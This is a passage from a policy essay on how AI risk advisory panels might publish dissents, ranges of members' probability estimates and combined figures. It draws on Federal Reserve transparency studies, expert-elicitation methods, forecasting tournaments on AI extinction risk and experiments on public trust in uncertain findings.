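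It also isn't clear that publishing the dissent would have changed the decision to go to war. Members of Congress could have read the classified estimate, but few did. A White House official told reporters in July 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read all of it.

AI panels also produce several versions of the same findings. The UN panel issues a full report, an executive summary and a press release, and the EU panel may base an alert on confidential company documents. Whenever someone shortens the text, a dissent can disappear without anyone deciding to suppress it. In the Safety Report's interim edition, the executive summary began on page 9 and Seoighe's objections were on page 86, so a minister who read only the summary would have missed them.

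A panel could require any summary of a disputed finding to mention the dispute in the same paragraph and give the dissenters' main reason in a sentence. The dissenters should approve that sentence, because the majority is badly placed to summarise an argument it has rejected. The rule would not bind governments or journalists, who write their own summaries, but it would give them an accurate one to copy.

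### What attribution does to members

The best evidence on whether publicity makes members less willing to disagree comes from something close to an accidental experiment at the Federal Reserve. Its rate-setting committee had recorded its meetings for years to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, members learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

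In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used transcripts of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings to compare discussions before and after 1993, when members learned that the public would eventually read their words. After that, members were less likely to voice disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, had proposed.

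Inflation also fell and Greenspan's reputation grew in the 1990s, so members may have had less to disagree about and less confidence in opposing him. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of publication.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to separate them in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They reasoned that publication should matter most to newer members, who still have a reputation to make, so they compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. This comparison would remove the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as falling inflation. They covered 149 meetings under Greenspan and used software to sort what members said into 40 topics.

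They found that when the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more data. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they spoke up less and kept closer to the topics Greenspan raised. This suggests that publicity made members work harder but also made them conform.

Hansen and his co-authors measured how much the topics one member raised came up later in what others said, to see which effect was stronger. Newer members became more influential after 1993, and the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm of conformity. Influence is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because colleagues can also pick up bad ideas.

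Both studies are about publishing everything members say. The Fed already published members' votes before 1993, and a panel that publishes only signed dissents would leave its discussions private. A member could test a half-formed objection on colleagues and drop it without anyone outside knowing. The Fed results are therefore a good argument against publishing transcripts of an AI panel's meetings, but a weaker one against named dissents. They also suggest that delaying publication gives only partial protection, because members changed their behaviour even though the transcripts would not be released for five years.

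#### Members with governments or funders behind them

Many members of AI panels have more to lose by dissenting than central bankers do. Members of the Fed's committee have long terms, up to 14 years for a governor. An EU expert might reasonably wonder whether the Commission will renew their two-year appointment after they sign a dissent that embarrasses it.

The pressure not to dissent may be strongest on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. At least eight of the 33 members listed in January 2025 worked in national ministries or government departments, and others worked for state agencies. These members may need a superior's permission to sign a dissent. The UK government also expects members to promote the findings in their own countries, which is awkward for someone who has just published an objection to them.

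Government nominees may also dissent because their governments want them to. A nominee from a country that hopes to attract AI investment might object to an alarming sentence because they sincerely disagree with it or because they were told to. Readers can take this into account only if the objection is published with the member's name and employer.

Industry money raises similar problems. Some academics who study AI depend on companies for grants, computing power or early access to models, and a few panel members, such as Joëlle Barral on the UN panel, work for the companies. A researcher who expects to ask a company for access next year has a reason not to sign a dissent calling its safeguards inadequate. Some safety researchers who depend on philanthropists worried about catastrophe may likewise not want to put their name to a very low estimate of the risk.

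We don't know how large these effects are among AI experts, and we can't estimate them from the Fed studies, but even a moderate effect would matter. Suppose the invented panel publishes the sentence "the chance is below 10%", which four of its 20 members reject. If each of the four independently has a 50% chance of writing an unsigned objection, the report will contain no objections about 6% of the time. If having to sign halves each member's chance of objecting to 25%, that figure rises to about 32%. A report without dissents would then be much weaker evidence that the panel agreed.

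A member who must sign an objection also has a reason to check the evidence and avoid claims that colleagues can easily refute. Newer members of the Fed's committee similarly brought more data once they expected the public to read their words. A panel that accepts unsigned objections might get more of them, but their average quality could be lower.

### Minority views without names

Meta's Oversight Board rules on cases about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. When its members disagree, the published decision explains what "a minority" thought without naming them. A panel of five members considers each case, and a majority of the whole board must approve the result. The board does not publish which members sat on the panel. This anonymity partly protects members from harassment, a serious risk when they rule on posts by politicians and armed groups.

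In its best-known case, in May 2021, Meta's Oversight Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but objected that the suspension had no time limit. A minority of members also wanted suspended users, at a minimum, to recognise that they had done wrong and promise to follow the rules before they could return. Meta and other readers can judge this proposal without knowing which members made it.

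However, readers lose some information when dissenters are not named. "A minority" of the board could mean one member or nearly half. Nobody can ask the dissenters how their conditions would work in practice, or whether new evidence has changed their minds. Outsiders also can't check whether the same members dissent every time, or whether the dissenters know the most about the subject. The public paper on Iraq had this last problem, because readers could have taken "some" to mean a few confused analysts.

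An AI panel could restore part of this information without naming anyone. It could write that "four of the 20 members, including two of the three specialists in biological weapons, think the chance is at least 20%" and then give their reasons. The count alone would not identify anyone, but readers could probably guess who the two specialists are. The panel would have to let the members concerned decide whether the description of their expertise was too revealing.

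The panel's chair could also pass written questions from governments to the minority and publish the answers unsigned. This would allow some of the questioning that naming dissenters makes possible, though it is easier to be vague in writing than in person.

Anonymous dissents also hide members' interests, which is harder to fix. Suppose three members object that a panel has exaggerated the risks of releasing powerful models openly, and two of them work for companies that release such models. Their argument might still be right, and readers can assess any part of it that rests on public evidence. But part of any expert's dissent rests on the expert's judgement, especially about systems that don't exist yet, and readers need to know about the two employers to decide how far to trust that judgement. The panel could publish the interests without the names, but if it has only two industry members,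 that would identify both.

Members could choose whether to sign their dissents, so that those with secure jobs could take questions in public and the others could still give their reasons. Over time, though, readers might suspect that members who didn't sign had something to hide, which would again put pressure on members to sign.

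## Published ranges of probability estimates

A panel can publish a range of estimates by asking every member for the probability of one defined event and printing all the answers, usually without names. Some members who would never sign a dissent might still give an anonymous number. Members with unusual views don't have to defend them in public, and members who are too busy or too polite to object still appear in the results. On the invented panel, the results would show the six estimates of 0.1% as clearly as the two estimates of 50%.

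None of the three AI panels seems to have tried this. It takes a lot of preparation, and many people share Hinton's doubt that anyone knows how to estimate the risk.

### Collecting the estimates

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. The panel defines the event and the deadline.
2. Each member privately gives a probability and the reasons for it.
3. Members read one another's reasons, without names, and discuss them.
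4. Each member privately gives a second probability, which may be the same as the first.
5. The panel publishes the spread of the second answers, and ideally of the first answers too.

Defining the event is hard. FRI's researchers spent about six months on definitions for their 2022 tournament, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, so Karger's team wrote about three pages defining an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

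Estimates depend heavily on which event forecasters are asked about. The AI experts whose median was 3% for extinction by 2100 gave a median of 12% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2%. If a panel asked only about "catastrophe", members who agreed completely could give different numbers because they had different events in mind.

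Steps 2 to 4 come from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Participants don't know who gave which answer, so they have less reason to defer to the most senior person. The facilitator often ends the rounds when the answers are close enough together. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatments for obstetric fistula, criticises both committees and Delphi studies for trying to eliminate uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. A panel that wants to report disagreement can avoid this by fixing the number of rounds in advance.

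The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a newer version of Delphi, does not aim for agreement. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored emerging issues anonymously in two rounds. Between rounds, they discussed what the terms meant without seeking consensus. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* applied the same rules to AI and national security with 33 participants from eight countries. They scored issues, which is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but the project shows that specialists from several countries will use this method on a sensitive AI topic.

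In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, each expert gave a best estimate with a lower and an upper limit. An AI panel could also ask members how far their estimates might move after another year of evidence. Two members might both say 5%, but one might expect to stay between 4% and 6% while the other could imagine ending up at 0.5% or 30%. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether to wait for more research.

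Publishing both rounds of estimates lets readers see how they changed during the discussion. In the tournament's first, private round, the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%, which roughly halved the gap in percentage points but left the experts' estimate about eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez that he wouldn't put much weight on the narrowing, partly because news during the tournament may have reassured the experts.

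### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Experts can be confidently wrong, so some elicitation methods test them first. The best known is the Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, which used the model to forecast antibiotic resistance, describes two kinds of question. Questions of interest are ones that data cannot yet answer. Calibration questions cover closely related matters, and the analysts know the answers or will learn them during the study.

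In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, for example, the questions of interest were about future food prices, and the calibration questions were about past price changes. The experts helped reword the questions so that everyone understood them the same way, then gave their estimates confidentially to a facilitator.

*Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* explains that experts answer each question with three figures: a best estimate, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 calibration questions, if an expert judges uncertainty well, the true value should fall below the low figure about once and above the high figure about once. An expert whose ranges miss the true value on eight of the 20 is overconfident and gets a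 very poor score for accuracy.

Scoring accuracy alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a World Health Organization study, notes that even large differences in an expert's ranges change the information score only modestly. The model multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight in the combined answer.

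*A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* defends weighting experts by their scores on calibration questions, using a test on 62 past studies. Researchers split each study's calibration questions in two, set the weights using one part and checked the combined answer against the other. They repeated this for every possible split. The commentary, by scientists who had used the method to estimate how much ice sheets will add to sea level, treats the results as clearly favouring score-based weights over equal weights.

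The method is much harder to use on catastrophic AI risk, because nobody can write calibration questions about past AI catastrophes. A panel could instead use near-term questions, such as benchmark results or the cost of the largest training runs. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. Weights based on those results would have left the eightfold gap between their estimates of extinction risk almost unchanged.

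*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". More forecasts from the tournament come due in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes checking whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risk. Until someone finds such a link, a panel has no good basis for giving one member's estimate of extinction risk more weight than another's.

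### The Federal Reserve's dots

Four times a year, the Federal Reserve publishes a chart, known as the dot plot, of the interest rates its officials think will be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. For each year, the chart has one anonymous dot for every official who takes part in the Fed's interest rate meetings, including those who currently have no vote.

The June 2026 chart showed disagreement about future interest rates that the vote did not. The voting members agreed 12 to 0 to leave the rate unchanged (Richter 2026, *“Regime Change” at the Fed*). But The Corner's *Kevin Warsh abandons forward guidance* reports that, of the 18 officials who submitted dots, nine expected at least one rise to be appropriate by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut.

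The chart's future is uncertain. The new chair, Kevin Warsh, did not submit a dot in June and launched a review of the Fed's communications (Saphir's *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, 2026). He suggested the format would probably change. The chart still came out in September, again without his dot (Bureaucracy Times' *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not*, 2026).

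Warsh's main complaint is specific to central banks. He thinks investors should react to economic data and not to guesses about what the Fed will do next. An AI panel sets no policy, so nobody can trade on its next move in the same way. He also said he saw little strong conviction behind his colleagues' dots. That remark applies to AI panels too, because a chart with one dot per person cannot show how sure each person is. Warsh submitted no dot himself, and everyone knew the missing one was his. On an anonymous AI panel, people might not know whose estimate was missing, so the panel should publish how many members declined to answer.

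In December 2021, Federal Reserve officials' projections of the federal funds rate for the end of 2022 ranged from about 0.4% to 1.1%. Inflation then rose much more than they had expected, and the rate ended 2022 between 4.25% and 4.5%, roughly four times the highest projection. The range showed what the officials thought, but the outcome could still fall outside it. The same is true of a panel's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Interest rate projections can be checked within a few years, but nobody may find out for decades that the whole panel was wrong about AI.

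### Britain's pandemic ranges

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a group of academic modellers called SPI-M advised the British government. *Real-time nowcasting and forecasting of COVID-19 dynamics in England* describes how its work moved from planning scenarios for hospitals to regular estimates of new infections and forecasts of severe illness. One of its main products was an estimate of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

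Several teams estimated R with different models, and *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* is about how to merge their results for England. The government published the result as a range, which for the UK was 0.7 to 1.0 in mid-May 2020. This meant the epidemic was probably shrinking but might be level.

A range like this expresses one group's uncertainty. It doesn't show which team gave which figure, or whether one team was far from the rest, so it discloses much less internal disagreement than the Fed's dots. The range was still useful because the number 1 meant the same thing to everyone. A probability of an AI catastrophe has no obvious dividing line, so governments must decide what level of risk would justify a given measure.

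Britain's experience before it published these ranges is a better argument for disclosure. In March 2020 the consensus in SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group, was that the epidemic was doubling every five to six days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* reports that on 20 March researchers presented SPI-M with evidence that confirmed cases were doubling about every three days, and that an analysis by Public Health England, a government agency, found the same. In 15 days, 1,000 cases become 8,000 if they double every five days and 32,000 if they double every three. The lockdown began on 23 March.

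Estimates varied widely, but those from the best-established modelling groups and the most prestigious journals dominated the discussion. The teams' work was also hard to compare. *Epidemic interventions* explains that the main groups made different assumptions about how the epidemic was growing, and that Imperial College London's model used a doubling time of five days while researchers in Manchester thought it was closer to three. A table of each team's doubling time would have shown this difference, but it is much less clear whether it would have led ministers to act sooner.

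### Turning twenty estimates into one

A minister who reads the invented panel's 20 estimates will still want a single figure that combines them. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes two ways to produce one. The experts can agree on a figure among themselves, or someone can combine their separate figures with a formula. Outsiders can check the result of a formula, but they also need to know why the panel chose that formula.

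The invented panel's estimates have a median of 1% and a mean of about 8.5%. The middle half, which excludes the five lowest and five highest estimates, ranges from 0.1% to 5%.

A less familiar formula is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n members (the twentieth root for 20), and converts the result back to a probability. For two members at 1% and 50%, the odds are 1/99 and 1. Their product is 1/99, its square root is about 1/10, and the combined probability is about 9%, compared with an ordinary mean of 25.5%. For the invented panel, the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.6%.

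Suppose a measure costs 3 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100. It pays if the risk is above 3%.

| Rule | The panel's figure | Expected saving | Is the measure worth 3 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 1.6 | No |
| Mean | 8.5% | 8.5 | Yes |

All three rules use the same 20 estimates, but they give conflicting advice. The two members at 50% supply 59% of the mean, but they are not the only reason the advice differs. Without them, the other 18 members still average 3.9%, which is enough to justify the measure. If the minister also ignores the two members at 20%, the mean falls below 3%.

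#### What each rule assumes

Using the mean treats each member as equally likely to be right. That is reasonable if the members hold rival views of the world and the minister can't tell which is correct, as with the "tool" and "agent" camps in Field's survey. The mean is also the natural choice for cost-benefit analysis, because a small chance that the most worried members are right can matter more than everything else. It is a bad choice if the minister has good reason to think the highest estimates are careless or insincere.

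The median does not depend on how far the extreme estimates are from the middle. If the two members at 50% moved to 99%, the median would still be 1%. It therefore works well when outlying answers are probably mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. It can be dangerous for estimates of catastrophic risk, because the most worried members may have noticed something the others missed.

The geometric mean of odds assumes that people are as likely to be too low by some factor as too high by the same factor. It suits a panel whose members start from similar assumptions and make random errors in weighing them. It also gives the same result whether the panel combines its members' estimates before or after they update on new evidence, provided they all update correctly. Suppose the panel learns of a test result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric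 mean rises to about 14% in either order. The arithmetic mean would be 27% if the members updated first, but 48% if the panel averaged first and then updated the average.

The geometric mean's weakness is that it is sensitive to tiny numbers. If the six members at 0.1% said one in a million instead, the mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would drop from 1.6% to 0.2%. A single answer of zero would make it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* left out the answers of zero when it combined the tournament's extinction forecasts. That makes the calculation possible, but it also excludes the least worried people.

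If members give ranges for a quantity instead of single probabilities, averaging can produce a range that nobody believes. Say one member expects AI to be able to run a laboratory unaided in 2 to 4 years and another in 20 to 30. Averaging the low ends and the high ends gives 11 to 17 years, which both members would think unlikely. Pooling the members' full distributions instead would keep two separate peaks. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* reports mixed evidence on whether averaging predicts as well as pooling, but pooling is better for a panel that wants to show disagreement.

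The three rules conflict only when a measure becomes worthwhile at a level of risk between 1% and 8.5%. If the measure in the example cost half a unit, all three would support it, and if it cost 20 units, all three would reject it. A minister can work out whether the rules conflict from the 20 estimates but not from a single combined figure, so the panel should publish all 20 even if it recommends a rule.

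Other people will also use the numbers in their own calculations. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy weighed the benefits of scientific research against the danger that it leads to engineered pandemics. He used the tournament's forecasts as inputs and called them "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. Karger advises people who do this to allow for more uncertainty than the published figures suggest, because the way the questions were asked may have affected the answers.

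### Tiny probabilities and the wording of the question

A figure such as 0.38% can look like a measurement. Panels can reduce this impression by rounding and by showing the full range of answers, since a range from 0.1% to 50% makes the uncertainty clear. Numbers also have to be compared with the words a panel would use instead, which can mislead too. Karger told Rodriguez about an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. A report that described her view only as "optimistic" would have badly misled most readers.

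More seriously, people may not have stable estimates to give. FRI found evidence of this when it put the tournament's questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'.

The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them the odds of some unlikely events, such as about 1 in 300,000 for dying from a lightning strike. Participants answered in the form "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. For extinction from any cause it fell to 1 in 15 million.

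It is hard to know which answers to believe. People who think in percentages may treat 1% or 2% as the smallest number available and use it to mean "very unlikely". But the examples may also have lowered the second set of answers. When FRI repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant that the event was as unlikely as the list allowed them to say, without having a specific probability in mind. The second survey changed both the examples and the format, so its results also don't show how much each change mattered.

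Comparisons can also improve a guess. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, but it shows that comparisons don't always lower estimates.

FRI had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Their answers may be steadier, since many have thought about these questions for years and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But expertise doesn't remove wording effects. *Is it so much to ask* points out that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for AI to match humans at all tasks was 2047, but their median for the full automation of human labour was 2116. The difference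 between the two milestones can't easily explain a 69-year gap.

Wording matters less when forecasters have a historical record. The tournament also asked about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, and experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer, about 0.004%. People can therefore agree on very small probabilities when they have some history to start from. They have no such history for AI, so the spread of estimates on an AI panel will reflect some differences in how members use small numbers as well as differences in what they believe.

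### Herding and exaggeration

Members may drift towards the first number they hear, especially from a famous colleague. A private first round prevents this during the procedure but does less about earlier influences, since many AI researchers have stated their estimates in public and the other members will have read them. Complete isolation would also have a drawback, because sharing information between rounds has made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, according to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. The best compromise is to let members exchange reasons but keep their numbers hidden until the second round is over.

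A member might also state a false number to influence policy, and the effect depends on the rule for combining estimates. Suppose the two members who say 50% privately believe 5% but want governments to act. Their answers raise the mean from 4% to 8.5%, while the median stays at 1%. Someone who wants to play down the risk would have more influence under the geometric mean of odds. If one of the members at 0.1% claimed one in a billion instead, the panel's combined estimate would halve, from 1.6% to 0.8%.

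The median is harder for members with extreme estimates to manipulate, but members near the middle can shift it a lot. If two of the members at 1% said 5% instead, the median would jump to 5% and the measure in the example would become worth buying. Some members can manipulate any rule for combining estimates, so a panel that publishes all the estimates without an official combined figure gives them less to manipulate. Members could still exaggerate their estimates to widen the range, because journalists tend to quote its ends.

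Anonymity makes exaggeration easier, since nobody has to defend an extreme figure in public. The tournament had two safeguards that a panel could partly copy. It rewarded accurate forecasts, though this wouldn't work for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the reward. It also paid cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful. A panel could require a written reason with each estimate and publish the reasons without names. A member who gave an exaggerated estimate of, say, 50% might then struggle to write an argument that colleagues found worth reading.

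### When to give no number

A panel shouldn't publish probability estimates if its members can't agree on how to define the event they are estimating. The spread would mix disagreement about the risk with disagreement about what "catastrophe" means, and readers couldn't separate the two. If the members' real dispute is over how governments will respond, the panel should publish one set of estimates that assumes government controls and another that assumes none.

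An advisory panel should withhold its range of estimates if members' answers aren't stable. The panel can test this by asking each member for a percentage and then, a few weeks later, for a "1 in X" figure, with both likely and unlikely events as examples. A government shouldn't rely on an estimate from a member who says 5% and then 1 in 50,000. If most members' answers are this inconsistent, the panel should report the result of the test instead of the numbers.

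A range based on few replies also calls for caution. If only eight of 20 members answer, the range may mostly reflect the views of those who felt strongly enough to take part. And if only two or three members know the subject, the panel can't honestly promise them anonymity.

Policymakers sometimes don't need a probability estimate to make a decision. Karger wondered whether people whose estimates of the risk differed tenfold might still agree on what to do about it, for example on whether AI companies should be liable for the harm they cause. He had no data on this when he suggested it. A panel could easily find out by asking its members about a measure before asking them how likely a catastrophe is. If every member supports the measure, the minister can go ahead without waiting for the probability estimates.

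## How governments, the press and the public read published disagreement

The main argument against publishing a panel's internal disagreement is that the public will trust the panel less, companies and governments that dislike its findings will cite the split as a reason to wait, and other readers will believe whichever expert they already agreed with. There is experimental evidence on trust and selective reading, but the best evidence on delay is historical.

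### Trust in the numbers and in the people behind them

Experiments on how numerical ranges affect public trust are fairly reassuring. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range or a sentence warning that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

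Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and left trust in the people who produced it almost unchanged. A randomly chosen reader who saw the range would trust the number less than one who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The verbal warning lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for its source.

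In October 2019 the researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment answered their questions. Readers who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people Covid-19 statistics with or without a range. They found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and no loss of trust in its source.

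A panel worried about trust should therefore print its members' estimates rather than write that "estimates vary considerably". But these experiments used fairly narrow ranges around quantities that statisticians had measured. Doubling the width of the range made little difference to van der Bles's readers, but the highest estimate on the invented panel is 500 times the lowest. A range around an unemployment figure also comes from the limits of a survey, and few readers would take it as a sign that statisticians disagree.

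Disagreement among experts seems to do more damage than other kinds of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants by the kind of uncertainty that readers saw. Readers believed a message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice mostly in experiments that showed experts or evidence in conflict. The review reports that disagreement never had a positive effect, and that ranges and probabilities never had a negative one.

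Both claims slightly oversimplify the results they summarize. Those results include an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved readers' opinion of the state of scientific knowledge, and one on chemical hazards in which ranges made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert. Many of the studies were also small, and counting significant results doesn't show how large the effects were.

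*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disagreement slightly lowered readers' support for a message, by 0.12 standard deviations, and had no reliable effect on how credible they found it. Ranges and similar technical uncertainty lowered support by 0.15 standard deviations, although that figure comes from only three results. On this evidence, disagreement doesn't clearly reduce support more than a range does.

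*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies of communicating uncertainty in general and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect was not significant in 23 of them. Most of the studies used invented communicators, though, and readers may react differently to a real panel whose members they have seen on television.

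The effect of disclosing disagreement also depends on the subject. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested a national sample of 2,247 Americans. Mentioning disagreement had some small negative effects when the subject was climate change, and none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Van der Bles and colleagues found similar results for numerical ranges on every subject they tried, from tigers in India to migration into Britain, but AI risk is more speculative than any of those.

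A reader who becomes less convinced after seeing a split may also be reacting correctly. Suppose a newspaper reports that the invented panel puts the risk at 5%, and a reader then learns that 11 of the 20 members put it at 1% or less. The reader ought to lower their estimate. In Undark's interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the psychologist Charlotte Dries used the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness to argue that society should want more trustworthiness instead of more trust, since trust does harm when people place it in someone who doesn't deserve it. An experiment that measures only trust can't show whether a panel deserved the trust it lost.

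Some studies test messages that report agreement among scientists, such as "97% of climate scientists agree". A preregistered meta-analysis combined 43 experiments with such messages on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised readers' estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but it raised belief in the fact itself by only 0.12. A panel on catastrophic AI risk can't honestly send such a message about the size of the risk, because experts disagree about it. It could send one about narrower findings that nearly everyone accepts.

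A panel may also be able to choose how it presents its disagreement. Gustafson and Rice mention some evidence that people prefer ambiguity to conflict, so readers may react better to experts who agree that a question is open than to experts who contradict one another. The invented panel could open with "all 20 members regard this question as unsettled" and then print the 20 estimates, but only if that statement is true. If the members who estimated 0.1% think the question is closed, the panel would be misrepresenting a dispute as shared uncertainty.

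There is less good evidence on conflict between named experts. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart found that disagreement and incivility between scientists made people less attentive to research and less accepting of it, according to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Wisconsin. *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* used data from a large American health survey and concluded that perceived conflict among experts shapes trust in them. But people who already distrust health experts may be quicker to see them as contradicting one another, and a survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

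Neither study closely matches a signed dissent in an official report, which gives readers the dissenter's name, their reasons and an employer to look up. Readers might trust the dissenter more than the panel.

### Picking the expert one likes

When readers see a range, they can imagine for themselves how the values within it are distributed. In two studies reported in *Seeing what you want to see* (2017), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people imagined distributions that suited their worldview. According to Gustafson and Rice, the studies were about climate change and gun control. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, but it weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

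If the invented panel published only the range "0.1% to 50%", a worried reader could assume that most members were near the top, and a sceptic could assume that most were near the bottom. In fact, 16 of the 20 members gave estimates of 5% or below. Publishing every estimate would show readers where most members stand, which is a strong reason to prefer it to publishing only the range.

Published disagreement can also polarise readers. In an experiment by Nan and Daily that Gustafson and Rice review, 338 students read about scientific disagreement over the safety of vaccines. Students who already supported vaccines became more supportive, and those who opposed them became less supportive.

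In the study closest to a published vote tally, Aklin and Urpelainen varied the share of experts said to agree about environmental policy, for example 60%, 80% or 98%. Across two experiments with 3,331 participants, more agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't. Gustafson and Rice suggest that near-unanimity may have confirmed the distrustful group's suspicion of collusion. Readers who distrust scientists might therefore find a panel that votes 16 to 4 more believable than one that votes 20 to 0.

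*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 600 and 1,001 people, in which admitting uncertainty lowered trust among readers whose beliefs the evidence supported and raised it among readers whose beliefs it contradicted. A panel that admits doubt about an alarming finding may therefore lose trust among people who were already alarmed and gain it among sceptics. An average across all readers, like those in the meta-analyses, could hide both effects.

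In an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who disliked immigration trusted a contested migration figure less than others did, but adding a range to the figure did not widen that gap. Other experiments have found that prior views do affect how people respond to a range. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things, since people can trust a range equally and still disagree about where the truth lies within it.

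Readers can also read a single agreed text selectively. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people vary considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely". Two readers of the UN panel's sentence that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" could infer very different probabilities without ignoring anything in the report, whereas someone who prefers the lowest estimate in a published list has to ignore the other 19.

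### Industries that sold doubt

The worry about delay has a strong historical basis. In January 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers claiming that "there is no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer and promising to pay for more research. Ten years later, an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The industry had been allowed to object to proposed committee members, which made it hard to call the result biased. Yet in 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

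Oil companies and their allies used a similar approach on climate change. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a communications plan that defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Three years earlier, the IPCC had concluded in an agreed report that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Gustafson and Rice cite the "unsettled science" message in both campaigns as an example of using uncertainty to misinform.

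In both cases the industry promoted doubt after an official panel had reached a clear conclusion. A company that wants a dissenting expert can usually find or fund one outside the panel, so keeping a panel's own dissents private gives limited protection against this tactic. In AI such experts are already easy to find, since Hinton and Narayanan have both published their views.

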